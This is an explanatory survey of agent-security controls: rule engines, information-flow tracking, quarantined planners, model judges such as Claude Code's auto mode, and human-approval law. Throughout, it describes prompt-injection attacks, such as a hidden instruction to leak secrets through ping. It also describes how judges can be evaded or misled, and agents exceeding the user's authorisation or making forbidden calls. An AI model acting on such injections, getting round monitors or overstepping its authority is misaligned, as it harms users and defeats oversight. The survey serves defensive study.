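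With OpenAI's gpt-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, 39.9% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the attack success rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. Shi and colleagues report that the agent still completed about as many legitimate tasks as without protection. Most of the remaining ASB failures involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Rules written by hand, using knowledge of which tools to trust, reduced the rate to zero.

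The 1.0% figure comes from a test in which Progent automatically approved every expansion. Shi and colleagues chose this setting to represent a careless user, but it also switches off monotonic confinement. The low rate therefore shows mostly that gpt-4o wrote sensible policies and that these attacks seldom caused it to write bad ones. Even without updates, the first policy reduced attack success to 2.5%. The rate was zero when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, but Shi and colleagues assumed that this reviewer was well aware of security risks.

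Attackers who know about Progent can target the policy writer instead, for example by adding an instruction to permit the tools they need. Shi and colleagues tried three such attacks, again approving every expansion, and the attack success rate rose only slightly. In their tests of newer agent models, 6.8% of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it, so the absolute benefit shrinks as models become more resistant to attack.

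Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions that needed approval, which suggests that users would not be interrupted constantly. But one task can involve several updates, so the share of tasks interrupted could be higher. Shi and colleagues had also allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools from the start, which would have removed part of the request at step 1 in the email example. A deployment that restricts reading as well as writing would probably need more approvals.

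The evaluation left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. The user asked the agent to book a hotel, so a policy that grants exactly the right permissions would still allow it to book the attacker's choice. Fixed rules can stop an agent from emailing a stranger during a hotel search, but they are much less useful against an advertiser who persuades the agent to choose a worse hotel.

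### Rules about what led to an action

Sometimes the tool name and arguments are not enough to judge a call. An email to an outside address may be harmless if the agent wrote it from a public brochure, but a serious leak if the agent had just read a confidential file on a stranger's instructions. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a system that takes this history into account. FORGE puts into practice much of the argument in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, which Palumbo and several of the same colleagues also worked on.

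FORGE records each message, tool call and tool result as a node in an event graph. It draws an arrow from one event to another if the first may have influenced the second. For instance, a message written by a model depends on every message in the history the model received. Before an action runs, FORGE turns the relevant part of the graph into a list of facts. Some describe events, such as "this is an email to an outside address". Provenance facts record which events depend on which others, and other facts give details such as a user's role or a file's classification.

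The policy is written in Datalog, originally a database query language. The conclusion of a Datalog rule holds when all of the rule's conditions hold. A rule can also be recursive, meaning that it refers to its own conclusion, so it can follow a chain of influence of any length. Evaluation always finishes on a finite set of facts and gives a single result.

In the example from Palumbo and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise a document from an outside vendor. The document contains a hidden instruction to send internal data to an outside address. The agent reads the document, then a confidential internal file, and then tries to send the email. The policy that stops it comes down to three rules, given here in plain words:

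- An event is tainted if it is untrusted input, or if it depends on a tainted event.
- An event carries a secret if it is sensitive input, or if it depends on an event that carries a secret.
- Deny an action if it sends something outside the organisation, is tainted and carries a secret.

The email is tainted because it depends on the vendor's document, which is untrusted input. It also carries a secret because it depends on the confidential file. It is going to an outside address, which meets the last condition, so FORGE blocks it. The block does not depend on the model recognising the hidden instruction or on how that instruction is worded.

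If the rules derive both "allow" and "deny" for an action, FORGE blocks it. If they derive neither, FORGE applies the default the organisation has chosen, so a policy can consist entirely of prohibitions and allow everything else. Progent always blocks an action that its rules neither allow nor deny.

Palumbo and colleagues tested the rule on an agent running GPT-4.1-mini, using a document that presented its instruction as part of a mandatory compliance audit. When the only safeguard was a prompt telling the agent not to leak data, it sent top-secret merger plans to the attacker in all five trials. With the rule in force, no data leaked in five trials, and the agent still completed the five legitimate tasks. The test was small and covered only one attack on a small model, but the mechanism worked as described.

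The event graph can also record approvals. In MALADE, a research system whose agents assess whether drugs cause particular health problems, an agent needs a supervisor's approval before it requests drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration's database. In 15 trials without FORGE, agents made 40 unauthorised requests. They made none with FORGE, because the policy required an approval granted to that agent in that session. The trials covered three questions, five times each, and the system answered correctly every time, both with and without FORGE. With FORGE, the average run lengthened from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds as blocked agents went back for approval. Palumbo and colleagues also stopped a coding agent from publishing its changes until security scans had covered every recent edit.

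### What tracking influence costs on AgentDojo

The rule against leaking secrets is a form of information-flow control, which labels data by source or sensitivity and keeps the labels attached as a program uses the data. In ordinary software, the code determines which inputs reach which outputs. Nobody can yet trace this in a language model, so *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* says that designers must assume everything in the model's context affected everything it wrote. Each output then carries the labels of everything in the context. After a few steps of a long task, nearly everything carries every label, and the labels no longer distinguish a dangerous action from a harmless one.

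Suppose a customer forwards a hotel confirmation to the airline's agent and asks for a flight that fits it. The agent reads the forwarded email, which is untrusted, and then her booking, which includes her passport number. If the airline used the rule above without an exception for the customer, the agent could no longer email the customer her own itinerary.

Palumbo and colleagues measured the drawback on AgentDojo, again with gpt-4o, by comparing a strict information-flow policy from FIDES, a 2025 system, with their own provenance policy. The FIDES policy blocks any consequential call once the agent's context contains untrusted content. The provenance policy checks whether the user requested this kind of action and whether its target came from an acceptable source. A payment can then go through after the agent has read a stranger's email, as long as the stranger did not choose the payee.

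All four rows below also include a simple AgentDojo defence that repeats the user's request to the agent after each batch of tool results. The tool filter is another AgentDojo defence, in which a model selects the tools a task needs before the task begins.

| Added protection | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
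| Tool filter | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE with FIDES policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| FORGE with provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

The provenance policy was nearly as secure as the FIDES policy and let the agent complete almost twice as many tasks. But the agent still failed about a quarter of the tasks it could do without the policy. The simple tool filter caused half as many of these failures but let through about three times as many attacks. The filter might be the better choice for an agent that drafts meeting notes, but a bank would probably want the provenance policy's lower attack rate.

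These attack rates somewhat overstate the damage, because AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful when the agent only attempts the attacker's calls. After Palumbo and colleagues removed the cases where FORGE had blocked every such call, the rates fell to 0.3% for the FIDES policy and 0.2% for the provenance policy. The results are hard to compare with Progent's, because 25.2% of attacks on gpt-4o with no defence succeeded in these tests, compared with 39.9% in those of Shi and colleagues.

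Checking an action against the rules takes very little time. With 32 agents running at once on airline customer-service tasks, FORGE's median decision took 0.19 milliseconds on the server and 0.72 milliseconds measured from the agent's side. Refusals add more delay, because a blocked agent has to work out what to do next. On AgentDojo, the provenance policy raised the median running time by about 6% and the mean from 5.93 to 7.70 seconds.

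Newer work tries to recover some of the lost tasks. *APPA* (2026) argues that agents get stuck because labels only accumulate and systems usually respond to a forbidden flow by aborting. It replaces the abort with recovery steps that the policy permits. Across two sets of tests, agents using APPA completed between 64.2% and 91% of their tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. If those runs were independent, that result is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.2% for the same attacks.

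### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Another approach is to stop untrusted text from reaching the model that decides what to do. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL as a system of two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and tool descriptions, and writes a Python program for the whole task. A quarantined model handles untrusted text but has no tools.

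Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize some meeting notes and email the summary to a named employee. The privileged model writes a program that fetches the notes, has the quarantined model summarize them, and emails the summary to that employee. If the notes contain an instruction to copy a stranger on the email, the quarantined model might repeat it in the summary, but the program has no step that would act on it. Untrusted data can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it cannot add a new one.

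Untrusted data can still supply a bad value. If the user had asked for the summary to go to whoever chaired the meeting, anyone who could edit the notes could choose the recipient. CaMeL also tracks where each value came from and checks a policy before every tool call. That policy might forbid sending private data to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

The drawback is that the agent cannot add new steps based on what it reads. In Progent's example, the instructions were in the "TODOs" email. CaMeL's planner would never see that email, so its program could not include the steps requested there. Published accounts disagree about how much this matters overall. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes task performance on AgentDojo as comparable, and Peters-Gill and colleagues call the drawback comparatively modest. Shi and colleagues criticize CaMeL for losing utility and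 for requiring the agent to be rebuilt around it. How much the limitation matters probably depends on how often users ask an agent to follow instructions written elsewhere.

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes a related system that splits an agent into a trusted part and an untrusted part with fewer privileges. The trusted part receives an identifier in place of any untrusted text. In tests on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded against this system, and a combined score for completing tasks while resisting attack rose from 27.84% to 55.67%, though many tasks were still left unfinished.

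These results come from 2025, and better models should complete more tasks under CaMeL, since it depends on a model's ability to write a correct program in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested an extended version of CaMeL with five models and found that the loss in completed tasks tended to shrink as the models became more capable, and was modest for the strongest. Other researchers are still developing quarantine. In *SPA* (2026), the quarantined model receives only the objective and inputs for a single step, has no memory of the plan and must reply in a fixed format.

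Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent hands work to another. They built a system in which a coordinating agent asked one agent to read job applications from a database and another to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. All three ran CaMeL. The database contained a planted instruction, which the coordinator and the database agent treated as data. But the coordinator then included the summary in its request to the Slack agent, which treated the entire request as coming from its user and added an email to the attacker to its plan.

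Their remedy sends instructions and untrusted values through separate channels, so that the receiving agent's planner never reads the values. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL running separately in each agent, and 0.0% with the separate channels. The planted instruction exposed a real flaw, but the benchmark's attacks seldom exploited it. FORGE addresses the same problem by recording dependencies across agents in a single graph.

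### A rule engine that companies can buy

Amazon Web Services has sold an enforcement point of this kind since 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Agents running on its Bedrock AgentCore platform can send their tool calls through a component called a gateway. Once a company attaches a policy to the gateway, the gateway blocks every call the policy does not permit.

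Companies write their policies in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for access rules. Each policy permits or forbids a kind of request based on who makes it, which tool it uses, which gateway it goes through and any further conditions. In one of AWS's examples, a user called "refund-agent" may process refunds of less than $500. The gateway refuses a request if any matching policy forbids it, even if another permits it, and the order of the policies doesn't matter.

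AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives a longer example, a policy that permits a bulk discount for Platinum customers who order at least 50 items, unless the order contains limited-edition or seasonal products. The customer's tier comes from a token issued when she logs in, so the model cannot change it. The quantity and product types come from the agent's tool call. The gateway also removes a tool from the agent's list if the policy would always refuse it.

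AWS chose Cedar largely because software can analyse it. Cedar has no loops and stores no state, and the Cedar Analysis tool converts its policies into mathematical formulas. The tool can detect a refund rule that requires a customer to be both Gold and Platinum, which no customer can be. It can also find conflicting policies. If one policy permits refunds under $100 to Gold customers and another forbids refunds under $500 to the same customers, no Gold customer will get a refund.

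Cedar Analysis can also compare two versions of a policy, much as Progent's solver does. Suppose a company blocks bulk discounts on limited-edition products, then limits the block to orders of more than 200 items. Cedar Analysis reports the new version as more permissive, even though the added condition makes the rule look tighter, because an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount that the old policy refused.

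Cedar's simplicity also limits what its rules can cover. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains that each decision depends only on the request and the context and tags supplied with it. A policy that caps refunds at $500 would allow two $400 refunds on the same order, unless the company added the earlier refund to the context. FORGE can express rules about earlier events directly, but its developers have published research code, not a managed service. AWS does not report how many attacks or mistakes its policies have stopped.

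### What the guarantee depends on

Critics can fairly object that fixed rules may still depend on a model to write them. In Progent, a model writes the policy, and in AgentCore a company can describe its rules in ordinary language and have a model convert them to Cedar. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* supports fixed rules but concedes this objection. An enforcement point can apply a policy perfectly even if no one has shown that the policy matches what the user or company meant.

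In Progent's defense, the model writes the first policy from the user's own words, before an attacker can interfere. AWS checks each draft against the available tools and tests it for contradictions. Both steps help, but a refund limit of $5,000 is as consistent as one of $500, so Cedar Analysis would not reject it. FORGE can also use a model to translate written rules, but people must validate the result before deployment. Its policy is fixed before the agent starts, so it cannot adapt to a task that its author did not foresee.

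Progent's distinction between narrowing and expansion can miss an attack that narrows permissions. At step 1 of the email example, the user approved Slack messages to anyone, because the agent had not yet looked up the user's handle. If an attacker had altered the result of that lookup, Progent could have restricted messages to the attacker's handle instead. The solver would have classified the change as a narrowing, and Progent would have applied it without asking the user. This would not have violated monotonic confinement, which prevents an agent from gaining permissions but does not ensure that the permissions it keeps are the right ones.

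The approver can also make mistakes. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a user who accepts a bad expansion or gives an ambiguous first instruction may leave the agent with more permissions than it needs. Automatically refusing all expansions would prevent users from accepting bad ones, and in their tests it let through fewer attacks than approving them all. But then the agent in the example could not have read the recent emails or posted the summary.

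A correct policy can still give the wrong result if the facts it checks are wrong. One of AWS's example policies forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, but the date it checks is an argument in the agent's tool call. If the agent gives the wrong date, the rule can permit a late refund. The company could have the refund tool look up the date in the order record instead. FORGE can take some facts from earlier tool results, so it depends less on what the agent states in the final call.

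Palumbo and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only if FORGE intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect and gives the policy accurate and complete facts. The guarantee does not cover actions that take a route FORGE does not monitor. An extra arrow in the event graph may cause FORGE to wrongly deny an action, and a missing arrow can hide an influence that a rule was meant to catch.

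A rule may also fail even when it is enforced correctly, because the person who wrote it misjudged what a tool can do. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, once required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown servers, but not for "ping", which tests whether another computer is reachable. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how a researcher showed that a hidden instruction could make the agent leak secrets through the address lookup that ping performs.

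Some policies use terms that no list of tools and arguments can define. "Do not share sensitive data" requires someone to decide what counts as sensitive, which depends on the situation. FORGE lets a policy call a classifier for such questions, and AgentCore now allows something similar. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* describes Cedar policies that get a score between 0 and 1 from Amazon's content-checking service and compare it with a threshold. The comparison is still a fixed rule, but the decision now also depends on the score the service assigns.

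## The case for letting a model judge each action in context

Fixed rules work poorly for terms such as "sensitive data" and for conditions that depend on what a customer said. Suppose the airline's agent must get a customer's consent before booking a flight. The agent will send the reservation system the same request whether or not it asked, so a rule that checks only the request cannot detect a missing consent. Supporters of model judges want a language model to read the conversation, where the evidence is, and decide whether the customer consented or had "a valid reason" to cancel, much as a human supervisor would.

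Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUARD*, divided the airline's written policy into 43 requirements. They found that 29 depended on the conversation or on something the agent should have looked up earlier, and that a program could check the other 14 from the call alone. They built a model judge themselves, but when they resolved the borderline cases against their own view, the number that depended on context fell only from 29 to 26.

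Fixed rules can search a conversation for particular words. Kang and colleagues note that PCAS, a FORGE-like rule system by Palumbo and colleagues, uses hand-tuned keyword lists in its published airline policy. A list containing "yes" and "confirm" would miss a customer who writes "sounds good, go ahead" and would accept "yes, but not on that card".

They also prove a limit on any check that sees only the call. Let A be the proposed call, H the conversation and earlier tool results, and p(H, A) the probability that the call complies, given both. The check estimates this probability from A alone, and its score is the squared error. The lowest average error it can reach is

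E[p(H, A)(1 − p(H, A))] + E[Var(p(H, A) | A)].

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even with the full history. The second is the error added by ignoring the history, and it is zero only if the same call is equally likely to comply whatever came before it. If half of all identical booking requests follow a clear "yes" and half follow no consent, a check that sees only the call can do no better than estimate 50% every time, for an error of 0.25. More rules about the call's arguments would not reduce that error. A check that reads the conversation could in principle reduce it to zero, although the proof does not show how well a language model would use the extra information.

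### The policy in the agent's own prompt

In the simplest design, the agent judges its own actions. The company writes its policy into the agent's instructions, and the agent, which already sees the whole conversation, decides whether to act or refuse.

*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a model follows a policy included in its prompt. The test set, PolicyGym, uses simulated business systems that researchers can reset after each run. Every violation involves using a permitted tool in a way the policy forbids, such as making a transfer above the limit or accessing someone else's record. When given requests designed to cause violations, Claude Sonnet 5 made a forbidden call in 98.5% of episodes without the policy in its prompt and in 14.8% with it. With the policy, it also refused 8.8% of legitimate requests.

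### A separate judge before each change

Kang and colleagues' PolicyGuard puts a second model, the judge, between the agent and its tools. Calls that only read data go straight through. Before any call that changes something, the judge receives the call, the conversation, the earlier tool results, the written policy and a checklist for that tool, drafted from the policy by another model. It marks each requirement as met or not met and returns "pass" or "block". A block comes with a short message about what to do next. For example, if the agent tries to book before offering insurance, the message is to make the offer and get the customer's confirmation. The agent can then try again.

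The comparison below uses the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench and counts a task as passed only if the agent succeeded in all four attempts. Each row uses the same model as agent and judge. ToolGuard is an earlier system that turns the policy into Python checks on each call.

| Model | Policy in prompt only | With ToolGuard | With PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
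| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

Most of the improvement came from better refusals. With PolicyGuard, all three models refused every time in the 24 tasks where the agent should turn the customer down. In the other 26 tasks, which require a change to a booking, Kang and colleagues found no statistically significant gain over the prompt alone. ToolGuard did worse on those tasks because it blocked too much, stopping 71–79% of attempted changes compared with 37–58% for PolicyGuard.

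The best evidence that context matters comes from a test in which Kang and colleagues removed the customer's and agent's messages from the judge's input. They kept the model and policy the same and used no checklist. Removing the messages cut GPT 5.4's success rate on runs that required a change from 26% to zero (0 of 104 runs), because the judge could no longer find the consent it was checking for.

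A separate judge also did better than having the agent review its own actions. When GPT 5.4 checked its own pending calls with the same policy and checklist, its score rose from 46% to 50%, compared with 58% under PolicyGuard. The separate judge added less than two cents to the cost of a task, but it added 13 to 45 seconds of delay, which a customer waiting in a chat would notice.

*Policy-as-Prompt* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) uses one model to judge the agent's inputs and another to judge its outputs, but neither examines each tool call. A language model drafts the policy from a company's design documents, and security engineers review the draft. Each judge returns a verdict with a reason, and ordinary software allows the message, blocks it or raises an alert. In the human-resources version, for example, the system blocks a request that contains an employee's home address.

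GPT-4o, acting as the judge, was correct on 73% of inputs and 71% of outputs in the human-resources application, and on 70% and 68% in a security-operations application. Each figure comes from only 100 examples, and GPT-4o is now an old model, but a judge that is wrong more than a quarter of the time is a weak control by itself. Models did worse at drafting the policy. The best one found 53% of the requirements that engineers had identified for the human-resources application and 19% of those for the security one. Reviewers may struggle to correct these omissions, because a draft doesn't show which rules are missing.

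### Guidance through a whole workflow

A judge that runs only when an agent makes a risky tool call can run too late or not at all. For example, a phone company's policy may require its agent to handle a faulty connection by diagnosing the fault, giving the customer an instruction and checking the result, in that order. The customer carries out the instruction on her own phone, so the agent may never make a tool call that triggers the judge.

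*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) describes a system for such cases. Before deployment, a language model turns the policy into a graph of the permitted workflow, with steps, branches and the condition for completing each step. The judge runs before the agent answers each customer message. It receives the policy, the graph, the conversation with its tool results, and a stored record of each request's progress. It returns the next step the agent must take.

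With GPT 5.4 as both agent and judge, the share of tasks that succeeded in all four attempts was:

| Tasks | Policy in prompt only | With PolicyGuard | With PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50) | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail (114) | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecom (114) | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

The retail differences are not statistically significant. Most of the benefit comes from telecom, which fits the design, since about half of the telecom requirements concern the order of steps, compared with only about 5% of the airline requirements. PolicyGuide handled 22 of the 24 airline refusal tasks correctly every time, slightly fewer than PolicyGuard, which handled all 24.

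The graph helped only when a separate model, the judge, tracked progress through it. On a smaller set of retail tasks, the agent succeeded 72.5% of the time with PolicyGuide and 57.5% of the time with only the policy in its prompt. When Kang and colleagues gave the agent the graph but removed the judge, success fell to 35%.

An agent can also get around PolicyGuide by ignoring its advice and repeating a blocked call. It intercepts the first unauthorised change after each customer message and tells the agent what is missing, but lets further changes through until the customer writes again. Kang and colleagues say that PolicyGuide should not be the sole control for high-stakes actions.

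### Guards trained on executed calls

PolicyGuard and PolicyGuide use general-purpose models without further training, while AgentPolicyForge trains a smaller model as its guard. In each round, an attacking model writes requests meant to produce either violations or compliant calls. A task agent that has not seen the policy proposes a call for each request, and the framework executes it in a simulated system and records the result. A language model labels the call as compliant or violating, while code checks the same policy conditions. The guard then trains on equal numbers of compliant and violating calls, including calls it previously misjudged.

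In use, the guard receives only what is available before the call runs: the request, the proposed call, the policy, the visible state of the system and the tool's description. It returns one of five levels, from "pass" to "block", and only "block" stopped a call in the main tests.

| Who applies the policy | Violating episodes let through | Legitimate episodes refused or blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, in its own prompt | 14.8% | 8.8% |
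| Claude Haiku 4.5, as a separate guard | 10.5% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-14B guard, before training | 19.6% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-14B guard, after ten rounds | 8.2% | 7.5% |

Training more than halved the violations that got through but doubled the false denials. Haiku, with no special training, let through somewhat more violations than the trained guard and blocked fewer legitimate requests, so the better choice depends on which error does more harm. The comparison with Sonnet is uneven because the guards judged a fixed set of calls, while Sonnet could revise its plan.

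These results provide little evidence about how well the guard judges consent or whether a reason is valid. A checker can detect every PolicyGym violation from a single call and the state of the system, so a company that had encoded those rules could enforce them with code. Shang and colleagues accept this and present the guard as a way to apply policies that nobody has encoded. The guard also transferred poorly to VIOLA, a collection of records from multi-agent systems, where it wrongly blocked something in two-thirds of the compliant records, though there were only 18.

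### Claude Code's auto mode

The best-documented model judge in commercial use is part of Claude Code, which originally asked the user to approve most commands and file changes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode that leaves most of those decisions to a classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The agent can read files and edit those inside the user's project without the classifier's approval. The classifier judges almost every other action based on the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from the classifier's input because they might lead it to a bad decision, and removes tool results because they may contain prompt injections. A separate filter scans tool results for injections before the agent reads them.

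This classifier is given much less text than PolicyGuard's judge, which reads everything. As a result, if the agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier cannot check whether the number came from a real search or the agent made it up. But in Anthropic's tests, adding the missing text made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request.

The classifier first makes a quick pass that leans towards blocking. Any action flagged there goes to a slower pass, which reasons about the action before deciding.

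| Test | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Missed violations among 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Missed violations among 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The sample also contains only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

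In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user might say "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) without meaning that the agent may overwrite the project's history. These errors are a problem for the argument for model judges, because consent is the kind of question that models are supposed to handle better than fixed rules.

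An outside test produced much worse figures. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand summary, researchers ran Claude Code through 128 scenarios that varied how much an action could affect and how risky the setting was. Of the 253 actions they examined, 142 went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode missed 81% of those and blocked 20% of the legitimate actions. Some actions never reached the classifier, but it missed 70% of the unauthorised actions of the kind it reviews. The scenarios were artificial, and a Claude model graded the actions before humans verified the grades, so 81% is not an estimate for ordinary use. The test does suggest that the miss rate depends heavily on how clearly the user's request marks the limit.

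Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports later tests in support of making auto mode standard on most of the company's subscription plans from August. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. Such commands are easier to judge than an ambiguous request to tidy up, and the testers were not working on their own projects. Still, the gap is large enough to count against the assumption that a person clicking through requests is safer.

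Anthropic also commissioned a prompt-injection test in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. But only about 0.09% of attempts succeeded against its models even with the permission checks switched off, so the test is better evidence that the agents resist injection than that the judge stops it.

### A model writes the policy and code enforces it

In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) propose a hybrid called Conseca. They agree that an action's safety depends on its context, since deleting an email may be right when the agent is clearing out junk but wrong when it is sorting invoices. But they do not want a model to judge each action, because text the agent reads during the task could influence its judgment.

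In Conseca, a language model writes a policy at the start of the task. It receives only the user's request, the tool descriptions and context that the developer has chosen to trust, such as the user's name and colleagues' email addresses. It does not receive the contents of emails or files. For each tool, the model specifies whether the agent may use it, conditions on the arguments and a human-readable reason. Ordinary code then checks every proposed action against those conditions.

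Suppose Alice asks the agent to answer any urgent work emails. An example policy lets the agent send mail from Alice's account to addresses at her company only if the subject contains "urgent", and forbids it from deleting anything. An email with hidden instructions cannot change this policy, because the model that wrote the policy never reads the email. However, because the policy checks the subject line for a keyword, it would also block a reply to an urgent message headed "Server down".

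Tsai and Bagdasarian tested a prototype of Conseca on 20 office tasks, using Gemini 1.5 Pro. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2 with a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, and none with a fixed policy that forbade every change. They then planted an email asking the agent to forward messages about security problems. With Conseca, the agent could forward them only when the user had asked it to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. The policy that forbade only deletion did not prevent inappropriate forwarding. The test was small, with a single planted message, and Tsai and Bagdasarian call the results preliminary.

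Like CaMeL, Conseca decides what the agent may do before the agent reads an email, so it cannot allow for instructions in that email. Progent handles this case by updating its policy. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that a hijacked agent could choose a series of actions that each satisfy the policy but together cause harm. It also objects that Conseca's guarantee assumes the model writing the policy is safe.

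### When the judge shares the agent's mistake

A judge is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the agent. The probability that a violation gets through is

P(agent attempts a violation) × P(judge misses it, given that attempt).

If an agent attempts a violation in 10% of tasks and the judge misses a random 10% of those attempts, violations get through in 1% of tasks. But if the judge misreads the policy in the same way as the agent, it may miss nearly all of them, and violations get through in close to 10% of tasks. The judge's average accuracy doesn't show whether it makes the same mistakes as the agent.

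PolicyGuard's results are fairly encouraging because the judge and the agent were the same model, GPT 5.4. In tasks where the agent should have refused, the judge blocked all 14 changes the agent attempted. A model can evidently catch some of its own mistakes when it checks a single call against a checklist.

The judge can also accept the agent's claims without evidence. In one case Kang and colleagues examined, the agent claimed that a gift card with $200 on it would cover a $192 fare difference, and the judge accepted this without evidence from a tool. The reservation system then rejected the payment because the balance was too low. Auto mode's classifier would have seen neither the agent's claim nor a genuine balance.

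Judges can fail on paraphrases too. A Gemini 2.5 Pro judge blocked a booking change because the customer had written "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead" instead of the literal answer "yes". The agent completed that task in all four attempts without the judge, but in only one with it.

People can also try to mislead a judge. Kang and colleagues tested this with simulated customers who claimed that a supervisor had approved their request, or that they had completed the required checks earlier. They also tested a false note of approval placed in the tool results. PolicyGuard's score on the refusal tasks fell from 100% to between 88% and 96%, while the agent without a judge scored between 67% and 75%. The judge's instructions were to trust tool results over customers' claims, which doesn't obviously protect against a false statement inside a tool result. Kang and colleagues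 therefore describe the judge's resistance as specific to the planted note they tried.

### Judges as one layer among several

Supporters reply that a model judge can be combined with other checks. Code can check the gift card's balance and a model can check whether the customer agreed to use it, so each does the part it is better at. This division worked by accident in the gift card case, when the reservation system caught what the judge had missed. Kang and colleagues suggest combining PolicyGuard with fixed checks and human review, and Shang and colleagues would use executable rules wherever complete ones exist.

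This seems right for rules that depend on a conversation, where the realistic alternative is often to trust the agent's own reading of it. But extra layers add protection only to the extent that their errors differ, and each layer can also block legitimate actions. Two independent checks that each block 5% of legitimate actions would together block almost 10%. A layer may also be less separate than it looks. For example, Anthropic has added a category of actions that auto mode should never approve, even at the user's request, including leaks of code or secrets, but the classifier still has to recognise that an action belongs in the category.

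As a final safeguard, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after auto mode blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

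## The case for human approval and reviewable records

Supporters of human approval think a person should decide far more cases than the few that auto mode hands back to the user. They think someone accountable for the outcome should decide on any action that is costly or hard to undo, and that anyone affected should be able to find out later who decided.

One reason to require human approval is that a person may know something that isn't in the agent's conversation or the written policy. An airline's duty manager, for example, may know that a storm will probably close an airport tomorrow. Another reason is that a person can take responsibility for a decision in a way a classifier can't, which would still be true if models became better judges than people. A passenger stranded by a wrong cancellation can complain to a manager, who has to explain the decision and may face discipline for it.

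### What governments ask for

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Providers must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

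Article 14 does not require a person to approve each action. Oversight has to suit the system's risks and autonomy, so monitoring and a stop button may be enough for some systems. Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, is the only use for which the article requires human confirmation before anyone acts. At least two competent people must verify the match, though EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border work. The article covers the people who oversee the system and does not itself entitle the person affected to see any record.

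It also does not apply yet. An amending regulation of 8 July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, makes it apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I. Systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design changes significantly, except that those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An airline's refund agent would probably fall under neither annex.

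*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for placing the duty mainly on providers, because design and the work setting also cause automation bias. For example, a provider can warn an employee about over-reliance, but her employer decides how many cases she must clear in an hour.

Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, announced a framework written specifically for agents on 22 January in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). According to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI*, organisations should define significant checkpoints that require human approval. Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* adds that they should combine these checkpoints with regular audits and live monitoring because of automation bias, and should settle in advance which team or outside supplier is responsible for what. The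 framework is guidance, but humans remain ultimately accountable for what agents decide, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Singapore Launches Governance Framework for Agentic AI at Davos* (2026).

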